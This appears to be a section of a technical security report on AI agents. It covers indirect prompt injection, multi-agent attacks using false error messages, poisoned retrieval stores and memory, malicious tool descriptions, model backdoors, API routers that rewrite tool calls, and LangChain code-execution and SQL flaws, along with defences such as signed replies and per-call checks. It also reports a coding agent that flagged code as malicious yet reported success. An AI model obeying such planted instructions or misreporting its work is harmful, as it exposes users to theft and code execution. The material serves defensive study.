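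### Authority in the Model Spec

OpenAI's rules for its models give model output less authority than the frameworks do. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Root rules, which nobody can override, rank highest. Below them come OpenAI's system-level instructions, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, and then guidelines that context can override. The lowest category, "No Authority", contains assistant messages, tool messages, and any quoted or untrusted text inside other messages.

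A model that follows these rules should therefore read an instruction in a web page as information about the page. It should read its own earlier output the same way. OpenAI includes the model's previous messages among the lower-level content that shouldn't influence how it interprets higher-level principles. If a model wrote "next, change the payout account" three steps ago, that sentence gives it no new reason to change the account now.

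Under the Model Spec, a tool call is an assistant message with a function's name in its recipient field, so it has no authority to instruct the model. The framework still reads that field and runs the function, which could be one that makes a payment.

The Model Spec governs how a model should weigh the text it reads, and the recipient field lets the application route the message, so the two don't formally contradict each other. OpenAI doesn't tell developers to execute every call without a check. But a developer might easily assume that the Model Spec's ranking also protects the application, which it can do only if the model always follows it. OpenAI states that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. The framework has no equivalent ranking, so it would run a call the same way whether or not the model had followed the rules.

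As an exception to the ranking, an instruction with higher authority can delegate authority to content that otherwise has none. A user who says "follow the steps in this file" gives authority to the file. A developer who tells one agent to carry out another agent's plan gives authority to everything the other agent writes, including anything it took from an untrusted source.

### Plans and memory

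Most agents feed their own output back to themselves. An agent with a long task often begins by writing a plan, then reads the plan before each step and records its progress. Suppose a sentence planted in an email leads the agent to add "confirm the new payout account" to the plan. Several steps later, the model reads the payout change in a short list of sensible-looking tasks written in its own style. The email may be far back in the context or gone altogether. A framework that compares each action with the current plan would find that the payout change matches it.

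Stored memory extends this problem across sessions. An agent might read in a forged email that a supplier has changed banks and save a note of the new account details. A month later, the user asks the agent to pay the supplier, and the framework retrieves the note and adds it to the model's context. The forged email is no longer open, the user's request is genuine, and the wrong account number comes from what looks like the agent's own records. To catch the problem, the framework would have needed to store the note's source along with it.

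Retrieved text can also gain authority from where it is placed in the context. The application sets the role of each message, so it can put a saved note into the developer's message, perhaps under a heading such as "facts about this business". A model following OpenAI's ranking would give unquoted instructions there a developer's authority, which is more than it gives the user. The forged email had no authority when it arrived. The model hasn't broken a rule in this case, because the application mislabeled the text.

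The same thing can happen when one agent calls another. The second agent needs a request to work on, and the user role is a convenient place to put it. OpenAI lets this role hold data other than what end users type, and calls it a "catch-all". When a framework puts the first agent's output in the user role, the second agent receives it as a request from its user, even though the output had no authority.

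### An attack on the orchestrator

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) measured how often this kind of trust leads to an attempt to run an attacker's program. They tested systems in which several agents with different jobs work together. In Magentic-One, part of Microsoft's AutoGen framework, an orchestrator agent keeps a ledger of the task and decides which agent acts next. Of the other agents, one reads files, one browses the web, one writes code and one executes it.

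The simplest attack begins when the user asks to see the contents of a file. The orchestrator sends the request to the file-reading agent. The file contains malicious code, preceded by a false error message saying that the user can view the file only by running it. The file-reading agent returns this text, and the orchestrator mistakes it for a report of why the read failed and tells the code-executing agent to run the file.

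Triedman and colleagues distinguish data, the content that agents produce, from metadata, the status reports and error messages that coordinate the agents. The attack disguises data as metadata. They describe the file-reading agent as a confused deputy that launders the attacker's request, because the orchestrator receives the request as the output of a trusted agent.

When Magentic-One ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, attacks using a malicious local file succeeded in 97% of trials, or about 58 of 60. The researchers tested two wordings of the user's request with three styles of false error message, running each combination ten times. They had altered the code-executing agent to write a marker to a file and stop at the point where it would have run the malicious code, so the 97% counts attempted executions. When they asked the systems outright to run malicious code, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time,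 averaged over all the orchestrators, and never completed the request.

The rate varied widely with the model. On the same local-file attack, Magentic-One also reached 97% with Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only 35% with GPT-4o mini and 3% with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The rate also varied with the framework. With GPT-4o, it was 87% in an AutoGen arrangement where agents take turns in a fixed order, 68% in the CrewAI framework and 8% in the MetaGPT framework. MetaGPT was still vulnerable, since a version of the attack that started from a web page succeeded there in 90% of trials with the same model.

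For AutoGen, the published averages for the local-file attack match the individual results listed under the web attack, and vice versa, so a pair of labels seems to be swapped. Because the individual results appear consistently in two places, 97% is probably the right number for the local file, but comparisons between the two attacks in AutoGen are less certain.

One agent's refusal didn't always stop the system from running malicious code. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent declined to produce malicious code, but the file-reading agent then wrote some as an example, with a comment warning against executing it, and the code-executing agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and put warnings beside it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which acted on that report and ordered the execution despite the warnings.

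Triedman and colleagues present their attack as distinct from indirect prompt injection, partly because three older injection templates almost never worked on the same systems. This report uses a broader definition that includes their attack, since the instruction sits in content that an agent reads while working. Their comparison does show that the disguise matters, because an order to ignore previous instructions mostly failed, while a plausible explanation of why a file wouldn't open often succeeded.

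### Requests from a peer agent

Lupinacci and colleagues tested whether a model that refuses a harmful command from one source will accept it from another agent. They built three small applications with LangChain and LangGraph and ran them with 18 models. In the first, an attacker typed the malicious request directly. In the second, a user asked an ordinary question, and the agent retrieved a document in which the researchers had hidden the request in tiny white text. The third used the same kind of document but split the work between two agents. The agent that read the document had no access to a command line, so it could only pass the command to the second agent, which had access.

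The command installed working malware on a virtual machine. Unlike Triedman and colleagues, who counted attempts, the researchers counted a success when the malware ran. By this measure, 94.4% of the models were vulnerable to the direct request, 83.3% to the poisoned document and 100% to the request from a peer.

Those percentages are shares of models, and a model was classed as vulnerable if a single attempt succeeded. Each model faced six versions of the malicious prompt, with up to three runs of each. The table gives a better idea of the size of the effect by showing how many of the six versions led to execution for selected models, including all three that completely resisted at least one route.

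| Model | Typed directly | Poisoned document | Peer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Across all 18 models, the peer route worked for roughly four-fifths of model-prompt combinations, and the poisoned document worked for a little under three-fifths. The difference is large for the more resistant models and small for GPT-4o, which ran the command fairly often whatever its source.

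Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. The experiment supports that conclusion but doesn't rule out other explanations. In the first two applications, the model saw the command together with a message that demanded immediate execution, in some cases with numbers in place of letters. The second agent in the third application saw only the bare command, and may have complied because nothing it saw looked like an attack. Its standing instructions also stated that other agents would invoke it to complete specific operations, which comes close to delegating authority to them in advance. The study doesn't include a run in which a user typed the bare command, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

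The reason the second agent obeyed may not matter much for framework design. If it obeyed because the suspicious wording had disappeared, passing the request through the first agent removed evidence that a model might have used to refuse it. If it obeyed because the request came from an agent, the framework supplied the trusted sender. In both cases, a command from a stranger's document ran because one component accepted another's output as a legitimate order.

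Both studies tested models that are now old. Triedman and colleagues used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two versions of Gemini 1.5, and Lupinacci and colleagues used models available in July 2025. Newer models may well refuse more of these requests, so neither set of percentages is an estimate for agents in use today. But how text gets from a document to a command line depends on how developers connect the agents, and a more resistant model doesn't change those connections.

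### Can an agent doubt its own planner?

The best defence of the frameworks' trust in model output is that an agent can't do anything if every proposed step is treated as suspect. Agents use models because nobody can write down in advance every step that a request will need. If the framework had an independent way to work out the right step, it wouldn't need the model. A second model could check the first, but it also reads text, so an attacker may be able to manipulate it too. Lupinacci and colleagues expect guardrails built from language models to share this weakness.

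The false error message was plausible because real files sometimes do need a different program. An agent that tries another approach after an error is also more useful than one that gives up. Triedman and colleagues acknowledge that multi-agent systems derive much of their value from this adaptability, and that defences against attacks could also block it. A rule that no agent may act on an error report would have stopped their attack, but it would also have prevented a lot of ordinary work.

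But the defence conflates deciding what to try next with deciding whether the user has authorised it. The model may be the only component that can make the first decision, but it doesn't follow that it should make the second. For example, an orchestrator can propose running a file because an error message suggested it, while ordinary code refuses to run any file that arrived from outside. The framework has still used the proposal, because it considered a specific action and answered it. The agent can then report the obstacle or try something else.

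In similar advice from the NCSC, David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends deterministic safeguards, which don't use a language model, to limit what the system can do. He also passes on a rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. He suggests that a language model may not be suitable for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

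The rule works well against the email theft described earlier, in which an employee asked only for a summary and an outsider's hidden request led the assistant to send out a private conversation. Under the rule, the assistant would lose the ability to send mail once it read the outsider's message, and the employee would still get the summary.

The rule works less well if the employee asks the assistant to answer customers' questions. The assistant then has to send mail after reading messages from strangers, which a strict version of the rule would prevent. An operator might relax the rule and let the assistant reply to whoever wrote. That would reopen the leak, because the hidden request was for such a reply, with the earlier conversation and attachments included. The operator would also have to limit what the reply may contain, such as no attachments and no text from messages the recipient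 hasn't received. Ordinary code could enforce both conditions, but it would have more trouble with a reply that paraphrased the private conversation, because the paraphrase wouldn't match any stored text.

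## How output comes to carry an attacker's intent, and why the cause is a separate fault

An attacker might shape a tool call by hiding a request in an email, planting text in a data store that the agent will search later, tampering with the model before the operator installs it, or changing the model's reply on its way back to the agent. The framework receives the same kind of tool call each time, but the operator would have to repair the mailbox, the data store, the model or the network path, depending on the method.

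### Indirect prompt injection

The usual starting point for this attack is *Not What You've Signed Up For*, by Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023). They showed that instructions hidden in documents, web pages or tool results can enter a model's context and change what the model does. Later work extended the concern to agents, where the hidden text can affect which tool the model picks and how it uses it, as Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*

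The attacker is usually not the user. *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (2025) distinguishes malicious users, who try to talk a model into forbidden answers, from external attackers, who never take part in the conversation. An external attacker manipulates what the agent depends on, such as web content, data sources and responses from other services.

In Mellafe Zuvic's threat model, this attacker controls content, such as a support ticket, a product description, an earlier tool result or a message from another agent. The attacker controls no code and can't change the framework, the tools or the operator's policy, so can act only through what the model writes.

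The attacker has to place the text before the agent reads it, but doesn't need to know when that will happen. The text normally influences the model only while it is in the model's context. *SOK*, a taxonomy of attacks on the data and tools that agents load while running, calls this transient context injection. The results can last much longer. If the agent changes a payout account, the change remains after the session ends, and the web page is still there for the next agent to read.

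### Poisoned documents, memory and tool descriptions

Some planted text lasts because the agent's software stores it. Many agents have a retrieval store, a collection of documents that the software searches when the user asks something. The software then adds the best matches to the context. The attacker needs to get one document into the collection, perhaps through a shared folder or a public page that the software copies. The document does nothing until somebody asks a question that retrieves it. It can then affect every user who asks a similar question, until someone finds and deletes it. Lupinacci and colleagues put their documents with hidden white text in a store of this kind.

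Memory is harder to clean up because the agent writes the poisoned entry itself. In the earlier example of the supplier's forged bank details, deleting the email would not delete the note the agent made from it, so the effect of that one message would last as long as the note. *SOK* therefore separates persistent memory poisoning from transient injection.

Attackers can also use tool descriptions, as Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) describes for the Model Context Protocol. When an agent's software connects to a server, it requests a list of the server's tools and puts their descriptions into the model's context. A malicious server can write instructions into those descriptions. They reach the model before it has called any of the server's tools, and they work even if it never calls one. A framework that requests the user's approval only before calling that server's tools would therefore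 request it too late. The instructions might concern a different tool, such as the user's mailbox.

This attacker controls the server and can influence the agent again each time it connects. The server could also send harmless descriptions during a review and different ones afterwards, so passing one inspection would be weak evidence that it is safe.

### Backdoors in the model

An attacker plants a backdoor before the agent exists, either by influencing the model's training data or by supplying a model that already contains it. The model then works normally until the trigger appears. The trigger can be an innocuous phrase, so the operator may find nothing suspicious in the text the agent read. The backdoor lasts as long as the operator keeps using those weights, and it may survive further training.

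*Fox in the Henhouse* (ICML 2026) tested a supply-chain backdoor on reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trying actions and receiving rewards. These agents did not use language models. Developers often train such agents alongside behaviour policies that they got from someone else. In the experiment, the attacker supplied one of those policies and had no access to the victim's parameters, rewards or observations. The policy made only legitimate moves, but those moves entered the victim's training data. Corrupting 3% of the data gave a peak attack success rate above 90% and cut the victim's rewards by 80%.

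That is good evidence that a supplier can plant behaviour without access to the victim's training code, but much weaker evidence about payout calls. The 90% figure is a peak, and a program that learns moves in an environment differs greatly from a language model that writes the name of a function. The experiment doesn't show how often a backdoored language model would produce a valid call with the attacker's chosen argument.

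Mellafe Zuvic separates two dangers in a downloaded model. The weights may contain a backdoor, and detecting one is an open research problem. The file may also contain ordinary malicious code that runs when software loads it. Scanning and safer file formats address part of the second danger.

### Responses rewritten by an API router

In the attacks so far, the model usually writes the attacker's tool call. An API router can cause the same action even when the user's request, the documents and the model are all clean, because it can change the model's reply afterwards.

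Developers use routers to reach several models with one key, to switch providers when one fails, to save money, or to get access where a provider's service is restricted. The agent has one encrypted connection to the router and the router has another to the provider, so the router holds the whole exchange in readable form. It doesn't have to break any encryption, because the user chose it as the endpoint. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, point out that these users agreed to let the router read their traffic, but not to let it change what their agents run. Agent software has no way to enforce that limit.

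An altered call still belongs under instruction hijack. Strictly speaking, it is no longer the model's output, but the framework runs it because it receives it as model output.

The router's operator can alter any reply while the traffic passes through, but some effects last longer. For example, the router might change the name of a software package in an installation command to a nearly identical name that the attacker has registered. Once installed, the malicious package would stay on the machine even after the user switched routers.

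Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, looked for routers that behave this way. They bought access to 28 paid routers through Taobao, Xianyu and shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post that works through the full paper, describes the procedure. The researchers opened an account with each router and sent a coding agent's traffic through it. They ran every returned tool call in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they could watch for unexpected network connections and file changes. They counted a router as injecting code only if it rewrote a call into a command or package that an attacker controlled.

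| Observed behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Hid the injection behind a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Passed on a planted Amazon cloud credential that someone later used | 0 | 17 |
| Passed on a planted cryptocurrency key that someone later used to take the money | 0 | 1 |

One of the two routers with triggers did nothing malicious for the first 50 requests. The other injected code only in Rust or Go projects, and only when the agent seemed to be running commands without asking the user. A developer who tried either router for an afternoon could easily have found nothing wrong. Liu and colleagues may also have missed some malicious routers, because they could make only a limited number of requests to each.

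Nine out of 428 is about 2%, but that isn't an estimate for routers in general. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026), a commentary on the study, notes that the sample came from grey markets, where problems are most likely, and that one malicious service among 28 paid ones is too few to support a rate. It also questions what the credential counts show, because if a request passed through several companies, any of them, not only the router under test, could have leaked the planted credential.

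Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested another part of the market. Their 20 services had English interfaces and offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. For most of the sample, the selection rules also required services to accept cards or PayPal. The researchers screened 3,332 responses to coding and setup requests and confirmed no injection. In the first round of tests, four services returned tool calls even though the request had disabled tools, but none did so in the second. The researchers never ran those calls and don't accuse anyone of malice.

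They also warn against pooling their rates with those of Liu and colleagues. Their requests were single and harmless, so they might not trigger an attack that waits for a long session or for credentials. Together the two studies suggest that tampering exists and that the choice of service matters, but they don't show how common tampering is.

Developers who choose a router also may not know which other services handle their requests, because routers can forward to other routers. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a developer buys from a Taobao reseller and configures only that service. The reseller uses an aggregator, which uses the large routing service OpenRouter, which contacts the company running the model.

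To see how traffic ends up in unexpected places, the researchers set up badly secured routers as decoys. Other people's traffic soon passed through them, including 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already set to run commands without asking. The users presumably didn't know their traffic was going through the decoys.

### What coding agents did with altered replies

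Liu and colleagues also sent altered tool calls through four agent frameworks to see whether the calls arrived in a usable form. Every rewritten command did, and so did 99.6% of the calls with a substituted package. These figures measure only delivery, so a permission prompt or a sandbox could still have prevented the action.

Fu and colleagues followed the calls further, to the point where the agent accepts or denies them. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls and tried each one on three software tasks, for 1,200 runs per configuration. They recorded the provider's replies once and replayed them, so the inserted call was the only planned difference between runs. In the crudest attack, the router replaced the whole reply. In subtler attacks, it appended a call to the genuine reply or had a language model rewrite the explanation to match the new action.

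Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of the inserted calls in any configuration tested, including some that were meant to be restrictive. Claude Code's plan mode, for example, is supposed to be read-only, but it enforces this through the prompt. The prompt can influence what the model writes, but it has no effect on a call that the router adds later. Other configurations used an automatic reviewer, whose requests went through the same router.

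Fu and colleagues excluded Claude Code's default mode because it relies on human approval, so the result does not cover cases where a careful person reads each command. They also tested two checks on Claude Code. A list of permitted domains and packages blocked 31% to 44% of the malicious calls, depending on how the router had inserted them. A reviewing model with its own direct connection to its provider blocked 39% to 64%. Both checks also blocked some legitimate calls.

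An altered call can be hard for a developer to notice. In a test by Luo and colleagues, Claude Code was fixing a bug in Django, a popular framework for building websites. The model's reply correctly kept the function `conditional_escape(value)`, which makes a browser treat a visitor's input as plain text. The router changed it to `mark_safe(value)`, which tells Django to skip that protection, so an attacker could plant a script that runs in other visitors' browsers. The unit tests all passed because they checked whether the feature worked, not whether it was secure, and the agent reported a verified fix.

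With such tampering, the code failed a hidden security test in 69.0% of runs across 12 Django problems and five models, compared with 10.5% of honest runs. The patches passed the public tests in 51.7% of the tampered runs and roughly 60% of the honest ones. On APPS, a larger collection of programming exercises, 99.7% of the tampered solutions that passed the public tests had the planted weakness. These results measure weakened code, not break-ins, and each comes from a single run of the experiment.

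Better resistance to prompt injection wouldn't have helped against a router that rewrites the model's replies. On a benchmark of general agent tasks, Luo and colleagues redirected the agent in 89.1% of cases by rewriting replies and in 42.6% by direct prompt injection. They caution that the two rates aren't directly comparable. The injection had to persuade a model, whereas the router only had to edit the model's reply.

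The researchers also tested CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection in which the model writes a program for the task and separate software controls what that program may do with data. The router attack's success rate against CaMeL was initially 14.5%. It rose to 50.1% when they had the router insert its action as the first line of the program, because CaMeL treats the program as trustworthy.

### Signed replies and sealed routers

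The agent needs a way to verify that the tool call it received came from the provider. Liu and colleagues propose that providers sign their replies, as mail systems sign outgoing email under the DKIM standard. When they wrote, they knew of no major provider that signed tool-call arguments.

Luo and colleagues built a working version called sign-c. A gateway next to the model signs the reply, and a small program next to the agent checks the signature before the agent acts. The signature covers only the parts of the reply that determine execution: the tool calls in order, with their identifiers, names and arguments, and the stated reason the model stopped. A signature over every byte would break whenever an honest router reordered fields or changed spacing.

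Let $\kappa$ be this reduction. Let $H$ be a hash function, which turns data into a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly match with different data. For a request $q$ and tool calls $c$, in turn $t$ of session $s$, the gateway signs

$$b = \langle s, t, H(\kappa(q)), H(\kappa(c)) \rangle.$$

The program beside the agent computes the same four values from the request it sent and the reply it received. It rejects the reply if any value differs or the signature is invalid. Changing the merchant's account to `acct_ATTACKER_999` changes $H(\kappa(c))$. Replaying an old reply fails because the session or the turn no longer matches. The agent's side also signs its requests, so the router can't alter them undetected.

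A router could also remove the signature and make it look as if the provider never sends one. Whoever runs the agent therefore has to know in advance that the provider signs its output, and needs the right key to check the signature. Both the key and that knowledge must come through a channel the router doesn't control. The scheme offers no protection if the router's operator also distributes the program that checks signatures.

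In the tests, sign-c rejected every altered reply, accepted all 694 of the clean replies checked, and added about 3 milliseconds to calls that took a median of nearly 18 seconds. But the only changes in the clean traffic were reordered fields and different spacing. Luo and colleagues didn't test replies that a router had reassembled from a stream or translated between two providers' formats. Translation is one of the main reasons people use routers, so false alarms may be more common in practice. The signature also doesn't cover ordinary prose, so an agent that extracts code from prose and runs it would need an extended version.

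In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed the router so that they wouldn't have to wait for providers. Their system, AEGIS, handles the readable traffic inside an enclave, a protected area that the processor isolates even from the machine's owner. The hardware can issue an attestation, a signed statement containing a fingerprint of the exact code in the enclave. The user, or the user's own coding agent, audits the published source code and rebuilds it to get the expected fingerprint. A program on the user's machine sends nothing until the two fingerprints match.

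The operator can still choose accounts and charge for usage, but can't read or rewrite the conversation. This also protects passwords and keys in the user's requests, which a signature on the reply can't do. (Sign-c has a separate encryption layer for that.) Xie and colleagues reproduced the four attacks that Liu and colleagues described, including the substituted package and the delayed trigger. All four worked against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS. Users have to trust 851 lines of code, and the local delay was about 6 milliseconds per request.

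A dishonest router operator has no reason to install AEGIS, so it helps only users who refuse routers without it. It also passes traffic through unchanged, so it cannot translate between formats. Its guarantee depends on how well the code is audited, because an attestation shows which code is running but not whether that code is good. AEGIS does not address physical attacks on the hardware.

Neither system prevents prompt injection. If a hidden line in an email leads the model to write the attacker's account number into a call, the model did produce that call, so the gateway will sign it and an enclave will deliver it unchanged. In the notation used earlier, a valid signature shows that the model answered $q$ with $c$, but not that $c$ is in $A$, the set of calls authorised for this user at this moment.

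### Two faults in five cases

Input-side poisoning corrupts what a model learns from or reads, while instruction hijack happens only when a framework runs the model's output. One can occur without the other.

| Case | Input-side poisoning? | Instruction hijack? | Repair that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A web page contains a hidden order, and the model ignores it | Yes | No | Remove the text or block the page. The framework has no hostile call to refuse. |
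| A poisoned document leads a chatbot to display a false telephone number as plain text | Yes | No | Correct the document and show readers where the answer came from. A check on tool calls would not run. |
| A hidden order leads the model to write a payout call with the attacker's account, and the framework runs it | Yes | Yes | Per-call authorization would stop this change. Cleaning the source would prevent further attempts from it. |
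| A router puts the attacker's account into a clean reply, and the framework runs the call | No | Yes | Signed replies or a sealed router. Per-call authorization would also stop this change. |
| The framework receives a payout call with the attacker's account and refuses it | Yes, if planted text caused it; no, if a router did | No, because nothing ran | The action check has worked. Someone still has to find the source. |

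Confusing the two faults can misdirect an investigation. Suppose a router rewrites a model's reply, and the company that loses money as a result assumes the cause was prompt injection. It could search every email for hidden instructions, find none, and switch to a model that resists injection better, but replies would still pass through the same router. To find the change, the company would have to compare what the provider sent with what the agent received, and its own logs may contain only what the agent received.

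The last case is easy to neglect because nothing was lost. But if the refused call came from a note in the agent's memory, the note is still there, and the agent might try again later or use a tool that nobody has restricted.

### Checking an action without knowing its cause

Mellafe Zuvic argues that a check on the action doesn't depend on why the model proposed it. If a hidden instruction and a backdoor each produce a payout call with the attacker's account, a check that compares that account with the operator's list refuses both calls.

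His LangChain test directly supports this, because the fixed tool call he used would have been the same string if a backdoor had produced it. The argument also applies to routers, because the check examines only the call that arrives. Its result is the same whether the model wrote the account number or someone changed it on the way.

Many other defences depend on the cause. Training a model to ignore orders in web pages doesn't stop a router from inserting a call. Gao and colleagues' attention-based detector looks for the passage that guided a call, but a call inserted by a router has no such passage. A list of permitted accounts doesn't depend on the cause, so it is useful when the operator doesn't know which attack to expect.

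Mellafe Zuvic states several of his control's limits. It doesn't detect or repair a poisoned model, and it doesn't restrict ordinary text that the agent shows to a user. It covers only the tools that go through it. Malicious code inside a model file is a more serious problem because, if it runs on the same machine as the framework, it might alter the check or use the merchant's credentials without proposing a tool call.

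The check must also be out of the attacker's reach. In the study by Fu and colleagues, the automatic reviewers received their instructions and returned their verdicts through the router they were supposed to guard against. A list of accounts stored by the operator avoids this problem, as long as the software doesn't fetch it through the same router.

An even larger difficulty is that a check that works regardless of the cause can still fail to identify the right action. It is easy to write a short list of acceptable bank accounts, but nobody can list every acceptable line of code. Both `conditional_escape(value)` and `mark_safe(value)`, for example, are legitimate Django code. When Luo and colleagues applied a fixed set of policy rules to their altered code, the rules flagged nothing.

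Liu and colleagues got a similar result with a gate for shell commands that refused downloads from unlisted domains and installations of unlisted packages. It blocked every injected command in their synthetic tests and wrongly refused 1.0% of harmless ones. But every attack got past the gate when they let the attacker host the malicious file on a permitted domain or prepare a local script for a harmless-looking command to run later.

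### Would there be anything to execute without poisoning?

One could object that this blames frameworks too much. If attackers couldn't poison what models read, the dispatcher would have few hostile calls to run, so effort should go into cleaning inputs and training models to resist poisoned ones.

The objection is right about many of the attacks described so far. The stolen email thread, the false error message and the documents with white text all began with planted text, and would have failed against a model that never followed instructions in such text. Fewer poisoned inputs should mean fewer attempts, whatever the framework does. For an agent with a direct connection to a well-run provider, planted text is probably a much bigger risk than a tampered reply.

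It is less convincing as a reason to leave the framework alone. A customer-service agent has to read messages from strangers, so its operator can't keep every hostile sentence out. David C of the NCSC warned that there may never be a complete fix for models that treat such sentences as instructions. The router attack needs no poisoned input, and neither does an employee who deliberately asks an over-privileged agent for everyone's salary.

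When planted text is the cause, the loss requires both faults, so fixing either one would prevent it. For a payment agent, the check on the payout tool is the better place to start, because the operator can write it once, whereas securing the agent's inputs means defending every mailbox, document and website it reads, many of which belong to other people. A check is less useful for a coding agent because nobody can list the acceptable edits in advance. Its operator gains more from connecting directly to the provider and tightening control over what the agent reads.

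## When output is run as code

In the payout example, the framework runs a function that a developer deliberately gave the agent, and only the account number is wrong. In an older form of instruction hijack, a program passes the model's output to an interpreter, which carries out whatever operations the output specifies, even if no developer offered them as tools.

### Sinks

In security engineering, a sink is a point where a program interprets a string as code, a query, a command or a file path. Sinks are much older than language models, and most useful programs contain some. They become dangerous when an outsider can influence the string that reaches them.

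| Sink | How data becomes a command |
|---|---|
| Code evaluation | Python's `eval` and `exec` run a string as program code, so any valid Python in the string takes effect. |
| Database query | The database decides what to do by reading the query's text, so a value pasted into that text can change the operation. |
| Shell command | The shell, which runs typed commands, gives some punctuation a special meaning, so a file name containing it can start a second command. |
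| File path | A path can include steps up to a parent folder, so a supposed file name can lead outside the folder the developer had in mind. |
| Deserialization | A program rebuilds objects from stored data, and some formats let the data name functions to call along the way. |

A browser that treats a model's answer as page code is also a sink.

The danger can be stated more exactly. Suppose a program builds a text $T(v)$ by inserting a value $v$ into a template, and an interpreter parses the text into a structure of operations. The value remains data only if the structure is the same for every value an attacker could supply:

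$$\text{structure}(T(v)) = \text{structure}(T(v')) \quad \text{for all } v, v'.$$

A hotel search for Paris and one for Rome both compare a stored city with the given one. If some other "city" makes the interpreter perform an extra operation, it violates the condition that a value must not change which operations run. A schema check won't detect this, because all three values are strings.

This condition applies only when a developer has fixed the structure in advance, but some applications ask the model to write the structure. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a guide to the technology's risks for industry and public authorities, gives the example of a web application that solves mathematical problems. A user describes a problem in words, the model writes code to solve it, and the application runs the code. An attacker can word the problem so that the code encrypts a connected database or returns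 its contents. The developer can't simply forbid code, because the application solves problems by running it.

*When Prompts Go Rogue*, by the security company JFrog, distinguishes "isolated" from "integrated" prompt injection. An isolated injection affects only the text a model generates, while an integrated injection affects a model whose output leads directly to commands or decisions. JFrog's example of an integrated injection is CVE-2024-5565, a code-execution flaw in the Python library Vanna.AI.

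### The LangChain flaws of 2023

LangChain once had a component, LLMMathChain, that was much like the mathematical web application. It is the subject of CVE-2023-29374. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) uses it to illustrate how an attacker can lead a model to write something executable that then reaches a sink.

Other LangChain functions had similar problems that were harder to see. A developer who wanted an agent to answer questions about a table of data could call `create_pandas_dataframe_agent`, whose name doesn't indicate that it runs code. The function gave the agent a tool called `PythonAstREPLTool`, which passed text to `exec`. The developer's call and the `exec` call were in different files, several steps apart.

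Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, built a program called LLMSmith to find functions that accept a user's input, involve a language model, and end by executing code from the model's response or from the input itself. RCE stands for remote code execution, in which an outsider runs code on someone else's machine.

LLMSmith works backwards from a sink such as `exec`. It finds the framework files that mention the sink, maps which functions call which in those files only, and identifies the sink's callers. It then repeats the process for each caller until it reaches a function meant for application developers, which gives a call chain from that function to the sink. Mapping only the relevant files made the search practical for large frameworks. LLMSmith searched all 11 frameworks in about 20 seconds, while PyCG, an existing tool that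 maps an entire codebase, produced no result for LangChain's roughly 1,600 Python files after more than 24 hours. LLMSmith doesn't track how values move along a chain, so the researchers checked each chain by hand.

It found 51 call chains, of which 44 could lead to arbitrary code execution. Those 44 amounted to 20 vulnerabilities, since several chains could share one. Five were in LangChain version 0.0.232 and two in LlamaIndex. Developers confirmed 17 of the 20, and 13 received CVE numbers.

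Auto-GPT, an early autonomous agent, had two call chains but no vulnerability, because it ran the model's code inside Docker containers, which isolate a program from the rest of the machine. This counts somewhat against the researchers' argument that conventional sandboxes may be too large for lightweight applications and that strict ones could stop a framework from working.

The researchers then tested 51 web applications that seemed likely to use the vulnerable functions. A model can invent a plausible result instead of running code, so LLMSmith requested three outputs that a model of the time could hardly get right without running code, including the hash of a random string, and required at least two correct answers. It then tried to run system commands and checked whether the server could reach the outside network.

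Attacks succeeded against 17 of the 51 applications, with code execution in 16 and SQL injection in one. The researchers had picked these applications because they looked vulnerable, so the one-third success rate isn't an estimate for applications in general. The results do show that the flaws in the frameworks' source code could be exploited in applications.

Liu, Deng and colleagues also give a reason to put the defence near the sink. Many different requests can lead a model to write the same code. A filter on requests would have to recognise all of them, but a restriction on what the code can do doesn't depend on how the request is worded.

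### Questions turned into database queries

In August 2023, Pedro, Castro and colleagues described a similar problem with databases in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*. A fuller version, *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, appeared at the software-engineering conference ICSE in 2025.

To answer a question, LangChain's SQL chain first sends it to the model with a description of the database and a prompt that asks for a query after the label `SQLQuery`. The chain then runs the text after that label on the database and sends the results back to the model, which writes an answer in ordinary language. A related component, the SQL agent, can run several queries before answering.

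The researchers built a test job marketplace where users could ask a chatbot about vacancies. They ran it with LangChain 0.1.0 and GPT-3.5 and repeated each of seven representative attacks 20 times.

With LangChain's default prompt, the model wrote whatever query a user asked for. Users could delete a table, change records or read everyone's personal details, and all three attacks worked in every run. The database account in the test had permission to run any statement on any table, so the prompt was the only safeguard. A read-only account would have prevented the deletions and changes, but not the reading.

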